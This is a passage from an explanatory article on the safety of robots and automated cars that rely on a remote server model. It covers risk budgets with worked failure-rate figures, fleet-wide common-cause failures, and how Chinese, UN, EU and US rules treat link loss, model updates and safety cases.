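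The black channel turns a communication fault into a stop but doesn't keep the connection working, so it is only as safe as the stop. It also relies on a trustworthy sender, which in a factory is usually a certified safety controller running a short, thoroughly tested program. If a neural network on a server reports "path clear" when a child is in the way, the message still arrives on time, in order and with a valid checksum. These checks would also have missed the effects of the server settings that corrupted some of Claude's answers in 2025, because the damage happened before any message was sent.

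One solution is to treat the server as part of the black channel and trust nothing that comes from it. The on-board filter then has to check the content of every answer using the device's own sensors. For harms that those sensors cannot measure, the safety case still needs evidence about the model.

### A risk budget

A *risk budget* divides the acceptable rate of dangerous failures between their causes. Suppose the delivery robot loses its link once every 10 hours, and its fallback fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. If the two are independent,

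dangerous failures per hour = 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000

This is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would have about 88 dangerous failures a year. Not all of them would hurt somebody, because often nobody is nearby.

The makers also need evidence for both numbers. They could measure the rate of link losses from the fleet within hours. To be 95% confident that the fallback fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 uses without a dangerous failure. If each robot lost its link once every 10 hours, 1,000 robots would reach that number in 12.5 days. The makers could instead cut the link deliberately in trials, but those trials would have to include the busy crossings and wet pavements where real losses happen.

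Link loss is only one entry in the budget. With other invented but plausible figures, it might look like this:

| Cause | How often | Chance that it becomes dangerous | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Once in 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| False alarm | Once in 20 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Wrong answer that passes every message check | Once in 50 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
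| Undetected corrupted message | Once in 60 million hours | Certain | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 35 |

Here, a better checksum would not reduce the total, and halving the link losses would reduce it only from 35 to 30. Halving the wrong answers, or improving the filter that catches them, would reduce it to 25.

The multiplication is valid only if the fallback is as reliable during a link loss as at other times. Suppose 1% of link losses happen in crowds, where the fallback fails once in 100 uses. These cases alone would double the rate of dangerous failures from lost links. A single cause can also disable both the link and the fallback, such as a failing power supply that shuts down the robot's radio and sensors.

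### When the whole fleet loses the server

A shared server also breaks the assumption that robots fail independently. Reliability engineers often describe this with a *beta factor*, the share of failures that affect every unit at once. Suppose 99% of each robot's link losses affect it alone and 1% are server outages that hit all 1,000 robots. Each robot still loses its link once in 10 hours, but the whole fleet loses its link at the same time once in 1,000 hours, or about nine times a year.

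If the fallback worked equally well in both situations, the yearly total would stay at 88 dangerous failures. But the makers measured its reliability on robots that stopped one at a time, and a mass stop is more dangerous. Suppose the fallback fails once in 100 uses when the whole fleet stops:

| Type of loss | Uses of the fallback per year | Dangerous failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| One robot at a time | About 867,000 | 87 |
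| Whole fleet | About 8,800 | 88 |

The 1% of losses that are shared double the total. The extra failures also arrive about ten at a time.

Robots can also share a fault in the fallback. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, an average of one fallback failure in 10,000 uses could mean that robots fail independently, or that a software bug makes all 1,000 fail together in one outage out of 10,000. Tests on single robots might never reveal the difference. A fleet's safety case should therefore set a separate limit on the chance that many robots fail together, such as more than five within the same hour.

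### What the rules require when the link fails

China has the most direct rule for automated cars. Its first mandatory safety standard for them, GB 44721-2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles at levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard was approved on 30 July 2026, according to the industry ministry's announcement.

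Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told Xinhua that a level 4 car that cannot continue should try to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. That is most of the way to meeting the "floor" that Bryant Walker Smith proposed for the minimal risk condition, which a car that stopped in a live lane would not meet.

The June 2026 draft also covered link loss. 凤凰网科技 reports that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft required the car to complete a reasonable response using its local system, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. Internet Info Agency (2026) says the draft required level 4 systems to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving task. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but not that this clause survived unchanged. The draft would give already approved models until 1 August 2028 to comply.

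Local rules add duties for the operator. Under Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles, a driverless car that gets stuck must make a minimal-risk response, and the operator must dispatch someone to it within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author compiled with the help of language models. The rules also require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special permission, compared with one for every 40 in the invented fleet from the San Francisco example.

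The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The original text, which the European Commission has since amended, includes connectivity problems among the "critical scenarios" that a car must handle if they are reasonably foreseeable. If a failure prevents the system from driving, the car must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may therefore stop in a traffic lane if it cannot reach anywhere safer.

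The Commission's rules also prohibit remote staff from driving. Staff may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, but the car must carry it out. Smith described a different arrangement in Wuhan in early 2025, where Baidu's remote drivers could steer, brake and accelerate the robotaxis. With that design, a lost link can leave the car without a driver in the middle of a manoeuvre.

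The new United Nations rules leave more to the manufacturer. In June 2026 a UN forum approved a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

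Both UN documents rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. But the working group that wrote them listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first version does not address, as GlobalAutoRegs records. Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal for the next version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

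GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* fills part of this gap. It describes remote intervention as support for "tactical functions" while the automated system continues to perform the entire driving task. The EU rules use the same term for decisions that take seconds, such as choosing a lane. Under that reading, remote staff may advise on lane choice, but the car may not depend on them to brake. Neither the proposed guidance nor the EU definition of an automated driving system settles whether a server that runs part of the perception counts as remote support or as part of the system itself. If the server is part of the system, losing it is a system failure, and the car needs a fallback.

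The United States has no equivalent rule. Its road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In July it began work on voluntary guidance, with comments due a year later.

None of these car rules covers a delivery robot on a pavement. In the EU, such a robot would probably count as machinery. The current machinery directive requires an automatic stop when a machine under wireless control loses its signal. The regulation that replaces it in January 2027 instead requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation. The new wording is better for a robot halfway across a road, where stopping could be dangerous.

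### What the rules require when the model changes

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates to vehicles. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software in each vehicle, work out whether an update affects anything the authorities approved, and apply to extend the approval if it does. If an update fails partway, the vehicle must return to the old version or enter a safe state. China has a similar mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2026.

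These rules fit a split system badly, because the model on the server can change without anything being installed in the car. The EU's approval rules require the manufacturer to describe functions outside the vehicle, such as those on a back-end server. But they let the manufacturer identify the software by listing the versions in the vehicle's control units, so the list could omit a model on the server. A careful manufacturer would include that model and treat every change to it as an update.

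The EU's logging rules have a similar weakness. The car must record which software was present at each important event, such as a collision or an emergency stop, and when it requested remote help. The time stamps may be wrong by a second either way, so investigators couldn't tell from them whether an answer missed a half-second deadline. The device should keep a more precise log, with the age and version of every answer it used.

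The US Food and Drug Administration has an approach designed for models that change. Since 2022, the law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The agency's guidance on AI, finalised in December 2024, gives the plan three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one.
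3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

The delivery robot's makers could write a similar plan. It might allow them to retrain the obstacle detector on new streets if the position error stays below 20 centimetres, no more than 0.5% of test scenes change from right to wrong, and 100 robots first use the new version for a day. The plan would not cover a change that a cloud provider made without telling them, because nobody would have followed the protocol. The makers therefore need either their own server or a provider that gives notice of every change.

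Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A third party that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties. For a learning system, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to type-approved cars.

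The new machinery regulation has its own test, which covers both physical and digital changes. A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires further protective measures. A model update that lengthened the robot's stopping distance could meet this test even if it also made the model more accurate.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Link loss | Model change |
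|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Approved, applies from July 2027 | Level 4 cars should aim to stop in a safe area out of traffic | Separate standard for vehicle updates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | No detailed rule on connectivity | Updates listed for future work |
| EU approval rules for automated vehicles | In force | Stop in the safest possible place if the car can no longer drive | Follows UN Regulation 156 |
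| UN Regulation 156 | In force | Not covered, except for failed updates | Assess each vehicle update and extend the approval if needed |
| US change plans for medical AI | In use | Outside the plan's purpose | Planned changes need no new application |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies in stages | General duty to withstand faults | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU machinery regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Must not lead to a hazardous situation | New assessment after a substantial modification |

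Vehicle rules cover where the car should end up in more detail than they cover the server's model, while medical device and AI rules focus on changes to the model. A company that runs a split system would need to combine the two approaches even where the law does not require it. The UN rules may eventually combine them, but the proposed timetable in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* targets January 2028 for the first draft amendments and January 2029 for the last.

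### Criticisms of safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

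Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this naturally happens when people are asked to show that a system is safe, because they tend to look for supporting evidence. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one does this too, by listing the doubts that could defeat each claim and having independent reviewers look for more. For the delivery robot, a reviewer might ask how the version identifier could match while the answers differ. This reply is persuasive only if the reviewers have enough time and access, and the authority to stop the release.

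Companies also write their own safety cases, and much of the evidence may be confidential. A fixed test is easier for outsiders to check, but a manufacturer can tune its system to pass, and no list of tests covers every driving situation. China combines the two approaches, and the guide to its standards describes a review of the manufacturer's safety file together with track, road and simulation tests by third parties. These tests could easily include cutting the link to the server at difficult moments.

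Another objection is that a safety case describes the system only as it was when someone wrote the case. This is a serious problem for a split system, because its server can change overnight. UL 4600, which Philip Koopman helped write, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It addresses this problem by linking claims to measurements that the company keeps taking while the product is in service. If a measurement contradicts a claim, the company has to revise the case.

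How quickly this works depends on the claim. Together, the 1,000 delivery robots are expected to lose their links about 100 times an hour, so a doubling would be obvious within an hour. They are expected to have a dangerous fallback failure only about once every four days. If that rate doubled, the makers might need more than a month to be reasonably sure, and people could be hurt in the meantime.

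Critics also distrust the numbers in the risk budget. It multiplies estimates that may each be wrong by a factor of ten, so its total can look far more certain than it is. The total is most useful for comparing designs and finding the assumptions that matter most. In the fleet example, the result depended heavily on how well the fallback works when every robot needs it at once, which is also the estimate the makers would have the least evidence for.
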